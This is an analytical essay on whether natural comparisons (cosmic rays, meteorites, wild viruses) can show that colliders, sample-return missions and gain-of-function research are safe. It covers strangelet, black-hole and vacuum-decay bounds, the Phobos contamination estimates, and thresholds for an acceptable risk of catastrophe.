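The fragile particle that worried people at RHIC was the strangelet, a small lump of "strange matter". Protons and neutrons are made of smaller particles called quarks, of two kinds, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third kind, the strange quark, which is heavier and normally decays in a fraction of a second. But identical quarks cannot all occupy the same low-energy state, so a dense lump of quarks might have less energy if it contained all three kinds. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Ordinary matter would not turn into it spontaneously, because many quarks in a nucleus would have to change at once, but a strangelet that already existed might convert the nuclei it touched.

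Kent lists five conditions for a disaster: strange matter must be stable; negatively charged strangelets must be stable or nearly so; collisions between gold nuclei must be able to make them; a strangelet made this way must survive the collisions that slow it down; and it must then keep absorbing nuclei until it has consumed the Earth.

The charge matters because nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet would repel them, gather electrons and sit in the collider wall like an unusual atom. A negative one would pull in a nucleus, become positive, capture electrons until it was negative again, and then pull in another nucleus. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) describe how such a strangelet would sink to the center of the Earth after growing to about 0.3 billionths of a gram. It might eventually reduce the planet to a ball about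 100 meters in radius with roughly the same mass.

Most physicists think an early step in this chain would fail. Strange quarks are heavier than up and down quarks, so strange matter should contain somewhat fewer of them, which would give it a positive charge. Strangelets would also be cold, loosely bound objects, and making one in a collision between gold nuclei would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Jaffe and colleagues estimated the odds using data from an older Brookhaven accelerator, the AGS. When particles clump together after a collision, each extra proton or neutron makes the clump about 50 times rarer, and each strange quark makes it perhaps another five times rarer. A negatively charged strangelet as heavy as 20 protons would need 22 strange quarks. They estimated that one would form in about every 10⁴⁶ collisions, while RHIC was expected to produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over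 ten years.

That argument rested on theory and extrapolation, so it could be wrong. If it was, and a dangerous strangelet did form, Jaffe and colleagues knew of no absolute barrier to its rapid growth. The evidence from nature was supposed to cover that case.

### Bounds from the Moon and from exploding stars

The Moon has no atmosphere, so heavy cosmic-ray nuclei hit its soil directly, and both the cosmic rays and the soil contain iron. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that iron has struck iron there about 10²⁸ times at the AGS's energies and about 2 × 10²² times at RHIC's higher energies, yet the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

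Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by the 2 × 10²² cosmic-ray collisions on the Moon would give a risk below one in 100 billion. The actual bound derived from the lunar collisions was about one in 100,000, a million times weaker, because most strangelets made on the Moon would hit the soil too fast to survive. Estimating how many would survive required assuming that some emerge moving slowly relative to the Moon, and assuming how easily a strangelet breaks. The calculation also had to use iron in place of gold, because collisions involving nuclei much heavier than iron are so rare on the Moon that they give no useful bound at RHIC's energies.

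Dar and colleagues considered a worse possibility, that strangelets form only in the middle of a collision, at rest relative to the two nuclei's center of mass. RHIC would then make them almost at rest in the laboratory. Those made by cosmic rays hitting the Moon would travel at nearly the speed of light and practically all would shatter, so the Moon's survival would be no evidence that RHIC was safe. Jaffe and colleagues could see no physical reason to expect this. Dar and colleagues agreed that it went against expectation, but they wanted a bound that would hold anyway.

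They found a natural collider in the space between the stars, where two cosmic rays occasionally meet almost head-on. Slow strangelets from such collisions would drift among the gas, end up inside new stars and make them explode. The number of exploding stars, or supernovae, therefore limits how often strangelets can form. Let p be the chance that one collision between heavy nuclei makes a slow strangelet. Dar and colleagues calculated that over 10 billion years, the gas that goes into a star like the Sun would collect about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets. A galaxy of 25 billion stars would then lose

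(2.5 × 10¹⁰) × (10¹⁶ × p) / 10¹⁰ = 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year.

A typical galaxy has about five supernovae in a thousand years. Astronomers would have noticed if there were half as many again of a completely new type, so the number above must be less than 0.0025. That makes p less than 10⁻¹⁹. Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 2 in 100 million, which Kent converted into 120 expected deaths.

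If strangelets consumed stars too slowly to cause explosions, the stars would still give off extra light. On the most pessimistic assumptions about timing, this makes the bound 100 times weaker. The bounds for ten years of RHIC, as Kent reports them, vary enormously with what one assumes:

| Evidence | Main assumption | Risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron hitting iron at the AGS's energies is as likely to make strangelets as gold hitting gold at RHIC | 2 in 100 billion |
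| Moon | The same, for nuclei about as heavy as gold hitting iron | 2 in a million |
| Moon | Only RHIC's energies count, but iron can replace gold | 1 in 100,000 |
| Moon | Only RHIC's energies and very heavy nuclei count | no bound |
| Supernovae | Slow strangelets survive in space and destroy stars quickly | 2 in 100 million |
| Supernovae | The same, but the destruction is very slow | 2 in a million |

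### How the strangelet bounds could fail

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate and looked for ways around these results. The lunar bounds fail if gold makes dangerous strangelets and iron does not, even without unusual assumptions about speed. They could also fail if Jaffe and colleagues used the wrong formula for how fast strangelets emerge or how well they survive.

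The supernova bounds also rest on an uncertain assumption about how easily strangelets break. Dar and colleagues assumed that a strangelet moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light would survive hitting a nucleus, because they expected it to be about as tough as a nucleus. The bound depends on the cube of that speed, so if strangelets break at a tenth of the assumed speed, the bound becomes a thousand times weaker.

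Even a strangelet that survived these collisions might never reach a star. It might last anywhere from a millionth of a second to a million years, long enough to do damage at RHIC but not long enough to drift through space and join a star. It might react harmlessly with hydrogen, which makes up most of the gas in space, but dangerously with the heavier nuclei on Earth. Or the recoil from its own radioactive decays might speed it up until it broke apart.

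Kent also questioned the claim that positively charged strangelets are harmless. In the Sun, gravity would press nuclei against them despite the electrical repulsion, and a runaway reaction might follow. A strangelet from Brookhaven would have no natural way to get there, but laboratories reuse old detector parts, and a part containing a strangelet could end up on a spacecraft sent toward the Sun. Kent judged this risk pretty small.

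Some of these possibilities are more far-fetched than others. Dar and colleagues themselves mentioned that strangelets might stop being stable just below the mass of the Earth, so that stars could contain them without exploding. They calculated that this would take a coincidence of about one in 10⁴⁹. Kent's suggestion about decay is much less contrived, because lifetimes across a range of nearly 20 powers of ten would invalidate the bound.

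Jaffe and colleagues replied that finding a flaw in a bound does not make strangelets more likely. That is correct, but the case for safety then depends on theory. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that cosmic rays gave "ample reassurance". After Kent's criticism, they revised the paper to say that the evidence from nature is not central. Neither group had tried to estimate the chance that the assumptions behind its bounds were wrong.

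Later evidence supported some of the assumptions. RHIC collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and Ellis and colleagues report that the mix of particles followed the same pattern as in gold collisions. The speeds of the known particles also either matched what Jaffe and colleagues had assumed for strangelets or were spread more widely. This evidence makes it more reasonable to use iron as a stand-in for gold. But physicists had to run RHIC to get it, so it could not have supported the decision to switch the machine on.

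### Neutral black holes and dead stars

Speed also matters for black holes. A stable, neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass through the Earth in about 0.04 seconds. One made by the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it, although most would still escape. The long exposure of the Earth and the Sun to cosmic rays therefore provides little evidence about whether a trapped black hole would be dangerous.

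*Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) addresses the problem by looking at denser objects. A white dwarf is a burnt-out star that packs about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is far denser still. Even a neutral black hole slows down as it swallows matter and pulls on the matter it passes. Enough matter in its path would stop it, and it would then consume the star from within.

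Neutron stars are hard to use as evidence because their very strong magnetic fields, as Johnson explains, can slow cosmic rays so much that they hit the star with less effective energy than an LHC collision. Some white dwarfs are not dense enough to trap a fast black hole, and some also have strong magnetic fields, so only heavy, weakly magnetic ones are useful. Giddings and Mangano also found a way to use some neutron stars. If one orbits an ordinary star, cosmic rays can make black holes in the companion, and the neutral ones can then fly into the neutron star without being affected by its magnetic field.

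The rest of their argument depends on how quickly a black hole grows. In the theories with extra dimensions, gravity is unusually strong only at distances shorter than the crossover radius. The larger this radius, the longer the extra pull speeds a black hole's growth. Giddings and Mangano give the radius in angstroms (Å), each a ten-billionth of a meter, or about the size of an atom.

If the crossover radius is below about 200 Å, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. Above 200 Å, it might grow faster. But if the radius were above about 15 Å, stable black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. At any possible radius, therefore, at least one of the two arguments applies, and between 15 and 200 Å both do.

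They made this overlap harder to achieve by assuming that black holes would grow as fast as the physics allows inside the Earth and as slowly as it allows inside the stars. They also assumed that the most energetic cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, although the evidence increasingly pointed to protons. A heavy nucleus shares its energy among many protons and neutrons, so each one hits with less energy and makes fewer black holes.

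The strangelet bounds lacked this kind of protection, because Kent could weaken them by changing one assumption about an unknown form of matter. Giddings and Mangano also relied on theory, but they mainly needed to know how a black hole pulls on matter well outside itself, where the laws involved have a long record of passing tests.

### Vacuum decay and the missing observers

Another advantage of dead stars as evidence is that astronomers could have watched them disappear, whereas no one could have watched *vacuum decay*, the most extreme of the collider fears. Physicists think that empty space can exist in different states, somewhat as water can be liquid or ice, and its present state may not be the one with the lowest energy. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of the lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

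The objection about speed does not apply here, since a bubble could do harm without first coming to rest. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees counted the cosmic-ray collisions whose effects could have reached the Earth by now. Jaffe and colleagues updated the count to about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energies. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by that number gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Counting only nuclei about as heavy as gold raises the bound to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

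Jaffe and colleagues wrote that "our existence is evidence" that no such bubble had formed within reach. In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in this reasoning, since survivors will always look back on a past without a disaster. Ellis and colleagues again argued from the universe's survival in 2008 without correcting for this.

Tegmark and Bostrom used a different kind of evidence, the date of the Earth's formation. If disasters often destroyed planets, intelligent life would rarely appear late in the history of the universe, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, when the universe was about 9 billion years old. They combined this with an estimate of when habitable planets form and concluded that such disasters strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. Because colliders add very few collisions to those that occur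 in nature, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from the machines at less than one in a trillion per year.

This bound is more than 20 orders of magnitude weaker than the mistaken one of 2 × 10⁻³⁶. It also holds only if the Earth is a fairly typical inhabited planet and the estimate of when such planets form is about right. Because it covers only natural disasters, it does little to limit the risk from a particle that would be harmless at cosmic-ray speeds but dangerous at rest.

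The survivorship objection can also be criticized. The philosopher John Leslie popularized the example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad and survives because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, the Earth's survival could be evidence that collisions are harmless, even though nobody would have been around to observe its destruction.

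The disagreement is about what a survivor has learned. Imagine a million inhabited planets. If collisions are harmless, all of them survive, and if collisions are dangerous, only a thousand do. Learning that *this* planet survived favors harmlessness by a thousand to one, but learning only that *some* planet survived is no evidence either way, because some would survive in both cases. Philosophers have not agreed on which description is right. For a safety case, it makes sense to prefer evidence that does not depend on the answer, such as the existence of old white dwarfs and the rate of supernovae in other galaxies.

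### What a 100 TeV collider would need

The natural-exposure argument weakens at higher collision energies. The energy a cosmic ray needs to match a collider rises with the square of the collision energy, so matching a 100 TeV machine takes cosmic rays about 50 times as energetic as those that match the LHC. Cosmic rays become much rarer at higher energies, so far fewer such collisions have occurred naturally.

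Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, repeated the black-hole analysis for a 100 TeV collider. They assumed that black holes do not evaporate, though they regard evaporation as an inevitable consequence of quantum theory. They found that charged black holes would still pose no threat, because white dwarfs would have stopped such black holes and been destroyed, yet white dwarfs still exist. Their safety argument is incomplete for neutral black holes.

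The gap concerns theories with six dimensions, including time, and depends on the energy at which gravity becomes strong. If that energy is below 7.3 TeV, white dwarfs would have trapped at least one black hole and been destroyed. If it is 14 TeV or more, the collider could not make black holes at all. Between the two values, the collider might make them, and those made by cosmic rays would be moving too fast for a white dwarf to stop. Even then, a black hole would need more than 100,000 years to consume the Earth.

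Better measurements of what cosmic rays consist of would hardly help, since they could move the lower limit only to 7.4 TeV. Neutron stars could close the gap, because a black hole passing through one meets more than 2,000 times as much matter as in a heavy white dwarf. Sokolov and Pshirkov suggest looking for old neutron stars in the thick gas near the center of the galaxy, where cosmic rays would make many black holes. Those astronomers had found there were at most about 100,000 years old, too young to provide much evidence. Measuring the flow of very energetic neutrinos could also help, because a neutron star's magnetic field does not keep them from reaching its surface.

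For an 85 TeV collider, the supernova argument would be almost useless against strangelets. Dar and colleagues calculated that it was already about 53,000 times weaker for the LHC than for RHIC if strangelets form only at the new machine's full energy, which gives a bound of about one in 1,000 for ten years of collisions. The same formula gives about one in three at 85 TeV with the same number of heavy-ion collisions. A safety case would have to rely instead on the kind of evidence Ellis and colleagues used for the LHC, that hotter collisions, with fewer leftover protons and neutrons in the hot region, are less likely to produce strangelets. The argument against vacuum decay is less affected, since Hut and Rees found that proton collisions a million times as energetic as 100 TeV have occurred in nature, though the problem of missing observers remains.

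CERN is now considering a machine of this kind. Its *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) describes a 91-kilometer circular tunnel that would hold an electron collider for about 15 years and later a proton collider of about 85 TeV. The safety chapter concentrates on the electron machine. Its list of hazard types includes earthquakes, fire and monotonous work, but has no category for dangerous new particles. The proton collider is decades away and CERN's member states have not committed to building it, so there is time for a fuller assessment. Sokolov and Pshirkov's study covers only stable black holes, and a review as broad as the one in 2008 would also have to cover strangelets and vacuum decay.

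## Weaker natural comparisons: Martian meteorites and wild viruses

Outside physics, it is harder to show that the same thing has already happened in nature. Some scientists argue that samples from Mars pose no new danger because Martian rock has always fallen on Earth. Others defend experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, arguing that wild viruses are evolving in the same direction anyway.

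### Meteorites and spacecraft samples

Asteroid impacts blast rock off Mars, and some of it lands on Earth. David Paige, a UCLA physicist who works on the Perseverance rover, argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Black swans from MARS?* (2023) that, given this history, the risk of finding something alive in the samples is not very high.

The premise that Martian rocks often reach Earth is sound. According to the National Academies' *Planetary Protection Classification of Sample Return Missions from the Martian Moons* (2019), at least 15 arrive each year, with a total mass of about 100 kilograms. Most fall into the sea or lie unrecognized on land.

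The premise that meteorites bring the same kind of material as a sample-return mission is weaker. Mars has sedimentary rocks, but collectors have never found one among the Martian meteorites, probably because only young, solid rock survives being blasted off the planet. Perseverance has been sampling a crater that once held a lake, and scientists choose such samples because they might contain traces of life. Material containing ice or liquid water might never reach Earth intact as a meteorite.

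The journey is also much harsher for a meteorite. A rock must leave Mars at more than 5 kilometers per second to escape its gravity. The least damaged meteorites experienced shock pressures of 5 to 10 gigapascals (GPa), or 50,000 to 100,000 times the pressure of the Earth's atmosphere, and the most damaged experienced about 55 GPa. A few rocks arrive within months, but most drift for hundreds of thousands or millions of years while radiation kills whatever is inside. Entering the atmosphere then heats the outside of the rock, though the interior can stay cool. A spacecraft avoids all this by lifting the rock gently, sealing it and bringing it to Earth within a few years, so it could deliver a living microbe that no meteorite could.

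Martian rocks have caused no detected harm in recent times. But if a Martian microbe had wiped out a group of organisms 300 million years ago, nobody today could identify the cause.

### How much a microbe can survive

The meteorite argument works only if living microbes could have survived the trip, because otherwise the meteorites never exposed Earth to Martian life. Researchers usually test this with *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium that can withstand thousands of times more radiation than human cells can.

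Horne, Volpe and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Desiccation and Freezing on Microbial Ionizing Radiation Survivability*, measured the lowest dose of gamma rays that left no cells of the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* able to grow. The dose was 25 kilograys (kGy) for bacteria in liquid and 140 kGy for bacteria that had been dried for five days and then frozen. Drying and freezing helped baker's yeast and *E. coli* much less, and did not help *Bacillus* spores, which space agencies use to judge how clean a spacecraft is. Horne and colleagues attribute the difference partly to *D. radiodurans* having several identical copies of its genome, which help it repair broken DNA.

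A dose of 140 kGy would take 280 million years to build up more than 10 meters below the Martian surface, where the radiation is weak, and about 1.4 million years in the top 10 centimeters, at about 0.1 grays a year. The experiments delivered the dose quickly, so applying their results to Mars assumes that a dormant cell responds to the total dose and not to the rate. Horne and colleagues concluded that back contamination is possible if life ever existed on Mars.

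In *Microbe survives the pressures of impact-induced ejection from Mars* (PNAS Nexus), Lily Zhao, K. T. Ramesh and colleagues tested whether *D. radiodurans* could also survive being launched off Mars by an impact. They put cells between two steel plates and struck the plates with a third. The bacterium survived, but the pressures went only up to 3 GPa, less than even the least damaged Martian meteorites experienced.

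These results support both sides, because a hardier microbe is more likely to be alive in a rover's sample but also more likely to have reached Earth already.

### From Mars to Phobos

The meteorite argument became quantitative when the Japanese space agency JAXA planned to bring back a sample from Phobos, a moon of Mars. Impacts on Mars throw rock onto Phobos as well as Earth, so someone had to decide whether the sample might contain living Martian microbes. Under international guidelines, a return is "unrestricted", meaning it doesn't need strict containment, if the chance that the sample contains a single unsterilized particle is below one in a million. Otherwise, it is "restricted".

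A committee set up jointly with European scientists reviewed two studies of the question, one by a team called SterLim, which the European Space Agency sponsored, and one by a Japanese team. Both followed the microbes from the Martian soil to the surface of Phobos, and both identified Zunil, a young crater 10 kilometers across, as the main recent source. Their figures, as the National Academies committee reports them, differed widely:

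| Step | SterLim | Japanese team |
|---|---|---|
| Microbes in a kilogram of Martian surface | 100,000 to 10 billion | 100 million |
| Fraction that survives the launch | all (not modeled) | 1 in 10 |
| Martian rock that reaches Phobos | 1.6 million kg | 50 million kg |
| Fraction that survives hitting Phobos | about 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Share of the rock that stays where it lands | about 80 percent | 20 to 30 percent |

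The committee could not work out why the estimates of rock reaching Phobos differed by a factor of 30. The disagreement about whether microbes would survive the impact was easier to trace. SterLim had fired microbes in small basalt cylinders into imitation moon soil at up to about 2 kilometers per second, and survival varied by many powers of ten even at the same speed. The Japanese team fitted a curve to these results and extended it to about 20 kilometers per second. SterLim told the committee that such generalizations were unfounded, and the committee also thought the extrapolation was ill-advised.

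*Assessment of the probability of microbial contamination for sample return* (Kurosawa, Genda and colleagues, 2019) presents the Japanese team's model. When rocks hit Phobos, they break up, and most of the fragments end up in a layer less than a tenth of a millimeter thick, where radiation sterilizes nearly everything within about 2,000 years. The rest mix into the floors of the small craters the rocks make, where they are better sheltered. Overall, about one in a million of the transported microbes would still be alive on Phobos. For Deimos, the more distant moon, the figure was about 100 in a million, because rocks hit it more slowly. The most likely value for the chance of picking up a live microbe on Phobos was 1 in 100 million, and for a 30-gram sample the team was 99 percent confident of meeting the one-in-a-million limit.

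That confidence depends on the density of life on Mars, which nobody knows. Both teams based their estimates on the Atacama Desert in Chile. The committee noted that counts based on cell fats give 200 million to 10 billion microbes per kilogram there, well above the Japanese figure, and the contamination probability rises in direct proportion to the density. But the Atacama's microbes depend on photosynthesis, which is unlikely on the surface of Mars, and Antarctic soils contain far fewer microbes.

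The two teams gave the committee different advice. SterLim first recommended unrestricted return, then changed its mind because Mars might have an undetected large young crater, formed by an impact that scattered fresher material over Phobos. The committee thought this highly unlikely. The Japanese team said the inputs were too uncertain to tell whether the probability was above or below the limit, but still recommended unrestricted return because meteorites bring far more Martian material to Earth than the spacecraft would.

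### Comparing the sample with the meteorites

The National Academies committee worked this comparison out for a sample of 100 grams. At most 100 parts per million of it would be Martian, which is 10⁻⁵ kilograms. About 1 in 10,000 microbes would survive hitting Phobos, and 1 in 10,000 of those would survive a million years of radiation, leaving 10⁻⁸. Zunil alone has sent about 10⁸ kilograms of rock to Earth in the last million years. Roughly 1 percent of the microbes in it would have arrived early enough to escape the radiation, and at least a tenth of those would have survived the fall, leaving 10⁻³. The ratio of live microbes in the sample to live microbes in the meteorites is therefore

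(10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁸) / (10⁸ × 10⁻³) = 10⁻¹⁸.

The unknown density of life on Mars cancels out because it multiplies the top and bottom of the ratio equally. The comparison also doesn't need to assume that Martian microbes are harmless, because if they are dangerous, the Earth faces that danger with or without the spacecraft.

The result also holds under large changes in the inputs. If radiation kills nothing in either place, an assumption prompted by the later work on *D. radiodurans*, the ratio becomes (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴) / (10⁸ × 10⁻¹), or 10⁻¹⁶. The committee seems to have overstated one figure when it claimed that meteorites have delivered a billion times as many live microbes in the last 50 years as the sample would. It probably used a million years' worth of rock for a period of 50,000 years. At 100 kilograms a year, the factor is closer to 50 million, which is still ample.

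The committee recommended unrestricted return. Besides the meteorite comparison, it relied on sterilization along the way and on drying, which neither team had counted. Above the freezing point of water, drying kills even the most radiation-resistant microbes within months. But daily warming hardly reaches below 2 centimeters, and Kurosawa and colleagues report that the mission is meant to sample deeper. The radiation estimate also looks less secure now. The committee took about 20 kGy as the limit for dried, frozen *D. radiodurans*, which gave at most 125,000 years of survival on Phobos. A limit of 140 kGy would give nearly 900,000 years, and Zunil may be only 100,000 years old. The meteorite comparison is therefore the best of the three reasons.

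ESA's *MMX lifts off to Mars’s moon Phobos* (2026) reports that Japan's Martian Moons eXploration (MMX) mission launched on October 20, 2026. It should reach Mars around August 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Japan probe on its way to Mars moon in historic mission* (2026). JAXA's *MMX* website describes a plan to bring 10 grams of Phobos to Earth in 2031. That is a tenth of the sample the committee considered, so the ratio would be ten times smaller.

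The National Academies committee stated that none of this applies to rock collected on Mars. Perseverance's samples have not been through an impact or a long exposure in space. If scientists pick the places where life is most likely, they also can't assume that the samples contain the same density of life as the rock that became meteorites.

### Viruses that nature might make anyway

The gain-of-function dispute produced a similar comparison. In January 2012, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led the Wisconsin experiments on H5N1 bird flu, argued in *Nature* that the wild virus was already a threat because flu viruses mutate constantly. He thought it would be irresponsible not to study how H5N1 might start to spread among mammals. Later that year, Anthony Fauci, whose institute had helped fund the work, wrote in the journal *mBio* that a pandemic was more likely to come from nature than from such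 an experiment.

The possibility that nature might produce such a virus can be a reason to do the research, but it isn't enough to dismiss the danger. Natural flu killed tens of millions of people in the 1918 pandemic, so dismissing the danger requires arguing that a laboratory adds very little to the existing risk. Whether that is true depends on how often nature makes comparable strains.

Colin Russell and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2012 that some of the changes that had made H5N1 airborne in ferrets were already common in wild viruses. They used a model to suggest that the rest might evolve within a single infected mammal. They called this a potentially serious threat but said that assessing it would require more data.

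H5N1's own history weakens the argument. The virus first infected people in 1997 and has since spread through enormous numbers of birds, yet through the end of 2024 it had never spread steadily from person to person. If nature often produced strains capable of that, a pandemic should have followed. Perhaps such strains are rare, in which case a laboratory that makes one is adding something new. Or perhaps they arise often but fail to spread among people. The laboratory's strain might then fail too, which would be reassuring, but researchers would have to show this for that particular strain.

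The second possibility has some support. None of the ferrets that caught the Rotterdam virus through the air died of it, which suggests that a flu virus may become less deadly as it becomes more transmissible. But selection in the wild mostly favors viruses that spread well among birds, whereas the experimenters were deliberately looking for spread among mammals. Counts of wild infections are therefore weak evidence of how often nature produces a virus that is both deadly and transmissible among mammals.

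Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani, epidemiologists at Harvard and Yale, replied to the defenders of this research in *PLOS Medicine* in 2014. They argued that an accident could start a pandemic with a strain that did not exist in nature, and that safer research could provide much of the same benefit. They also doubted how much the experiments reveal about wild viruses. The effect of a mutation depends on the virus's other genes, so wild viruses may not evolve by the route that worked in one laboratory strain.

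Even a strain identical to a natural virus would not necessarily be safe, because a population's immunity changes over time. The H1N1 flu that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to viruses from about 1950, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. It mostly infected people too young to have been exposed to the earlier viruses.

A small addition to a natural risk can also be large in absolute terms. As a hypothetical example, suppose that nature causes a flu pandemic once every 30 years and that a research program raises the rate by 1 percent. That adds a 1 in 3,000 chance of a pandemic each year. If a pandemic kills 10 million people, the expected loss is more than 3,000 lives a year. The Phobos comparison avoids this problem because the sample adds so little to the natural risk, but nobody has shown that virus research adds similarly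 little.

Cosmic rays gave a stronger argument because two protons that collide at a given energy behave the same way in a star as in the Large Hadron Collider. The main remaining difference was the speed of the products, and physicists could look for evidence that accounted for it. With Martian rock and flu viruses, people select the sample or strain for the property that might make it dangerous, and a large number of natural events cannot make up for that selection.

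## How small a probability is small enough

Even a good comparison with nature gives only an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe, and someone then has to decide whether that bound is low enough. Institutions usually compare it with an acceptable-risk threshold and dismiss any risk whose bound falls below the threshold.

Regulators routinely dismiss ordinary hazards whose probability falls below a threshold. But a threshold of one in a million may apply to a year, a lifetime or a single experiment, and to each exposed person or to everyone at once. These choices can change the permitted risk by many powers of ten. An institution should also set the threshold before it calculates an upper bound on the probability, because otherwise it can call whatever number it obtained acceptable.

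### A "comfortable margin of error"

The physicists who reviewed RHIC in 1999 had no threshold for an acceptable probability. In the first version of their paper, Jaffe and colleagues calculated that if RHIC were going to make about one dangerous strangelet in its ten years, about 10,000 would already have come to rest in the Moon. They counted only collisions at RHIC's energies and let iron stand in for gold. Since the Moon is still there, they said the result left "a comfortable margin of error".

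The safety margin was much smaller than it looked. If the expected number of strangelets on the Moon is m, the chance that the Moon survived is e⁻ᵐ. If the collider were likely to destroy the Earth, m would be 10,000 and that chance would be practically zero, so the Moon's survival does rule out such a collider. But if the collider's chance of destroying the Earth is only 1 in 10,000, m falls to 1 and the Moon had a 37 percent chance of surviving. Its survival therefore can't exclude a risk that small. In a note added to the paper in 2015, Kent guessed that the reviewers had overlooked this point. They may have assumed that e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ would stay tiny whatever they multiplied it by, but the correction applies to the exponent.

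The same confusion affected how they described the evidence from supernovae. They wrote that this evidence put the rate of strangelet production a factor of 10⁸ below "the value required for the safety of RHIC". They meant the rate at which RHIC would make about one dangerous strangelet, and so would more likely than not destroy the Earth.

Dar and colleagues similarly said that their bound of 2 in 100 million for ten years showed that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million periods of ten years, and 50 million times 2 in 100 million is 1. The bound is therefore compatible with a high probability that the machine would destroy the Earth at some point in that time.

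After Kent criticized these statements, Jaffe and colleagues issued a second version. They refined the lunar calculation, which made the bounds ten times stronger, and removed the reassuring descriptions. They wrote, "We do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit", and relied on theoretical arguments to exclude a disaster.

Kent considered this an adequate scientific correction but was troubled by how Brookhaven handled it. As Kent understood it, the US government had authorized the experiments partly because of the first version, and Brookhaven made no apparent effort to seek approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected paper.

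### From radiation policy to a limit for the Earth

The supernova bound of 2 in 100 million allows 120 expected deaths. The weakest of the revised lunar bounds, 1 in 100,000, allows far more:

1/100,000 × 6,000,000,000 = 60,000.

The first version put that bound at 1 in 10,000, which allows 600,000 expected deaths in a population of 6 billion. If a negligible risk must mean well under one expected death, the probability must be well under 1 in 6 billion. The strongest lunar bound, 2 in 100 billion, comes closest but still allows about 0.12 expected deaths. Alvaro de Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors and the leader of a safety panel at CERN, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

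Regulators do something similar for smaller accidents, however, and Kent used their rules to derive a stricter limit. At the time, Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million per year. The rule protected the people most at risk from a site, and a typical accident of the kind it covered would kill fewer than ten. Taking five deaths as representative, the policy tolerates

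10⁻⁶ × 5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year.

Dividing by 6 billion people gives about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, which Kent rounded to 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The supernova bound for RHIC, spread over ten years, is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or two million times too high.

A second British rule gives nearly the same answer. *Mars Sample Return backward contamination*, a 2012 European Science Foundation study that compared risk limits in many industries, reports the Health and Safety Executive's target for accidents at nuclear facilities that kill 100 people or more. The Executive regards a yearly probability of 10⁻⁷ as broadly acceptable and anything above 10⁻⁵ as intolerable. If these limits fall in proportion as the number of deaths rises from 100 to 6 billion, they become about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 2 × 10⁻¹³.

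This scaling can be challenged because many safety limits apply to each individual and ignore how many people share the risk. Under a limit that allows each person a one in a million chance of death per year, a one in a million yearly chance of killing everyone would also be acceptable, even though it means 6,000 expected deaths a year. Such limits make sense for a factory or a waste site, where few people live close enough to be in danger, but they were never meant for a hazard that threatens everyone. The rule about accidents with 100 deaths shows that regulators also consider the total number of deaths.

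Counting future people makes the limit stricter still. Kent supposed that 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, with lifespans of 100 years:

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷ lives.

That is about 10 million times the present population, so the limit drops from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year. The radiation board's own guidelines gave this step some support by requiring at least equal protection for people living in the future. But those guidelines concern people who will exist and might fall ill. Whether never being born is a loss to someone is a separate question, and Kent conceded that it is difficult.

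Some physicists and administrators at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a more lenient standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. An asteroid 10 kilometers across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might not kill everyone, so the natural risk is perhaps 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ a year. Kent compared this standard to an industry that kills 10,000 people a year without their consent and points out that many more die of natural causes. The test puts a risk in proportion, but it is not a reason to accept one that people could avoid.

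The standards differ by 16 powers of ten:

| Standard | Highest acceptable chance of destroying the Earth, per year |
|---|---|
| No individual's risk of death exceeds one in a million a year | 10⁻⁶ |
| Asteroid test | about 10⁻⁹ |
| At most one expected death in ten years | about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| British radiation policy, scaled to 6 billion people | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| The same, counting future lives | about 10⁻²² |

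RHIC's supernova bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ meets only the first standard, so anyone who calls the bound negligible is relying on a standard that doesn't depend on how many people would die.

Kent partly accepted the obvious objection that the stricter limits ignore the benefits of research. A collider might lead to an unforeseen discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. But while benefits can show that a risk is worth taking, they can't make it negligible, which is what the laboratory had told the public it was.

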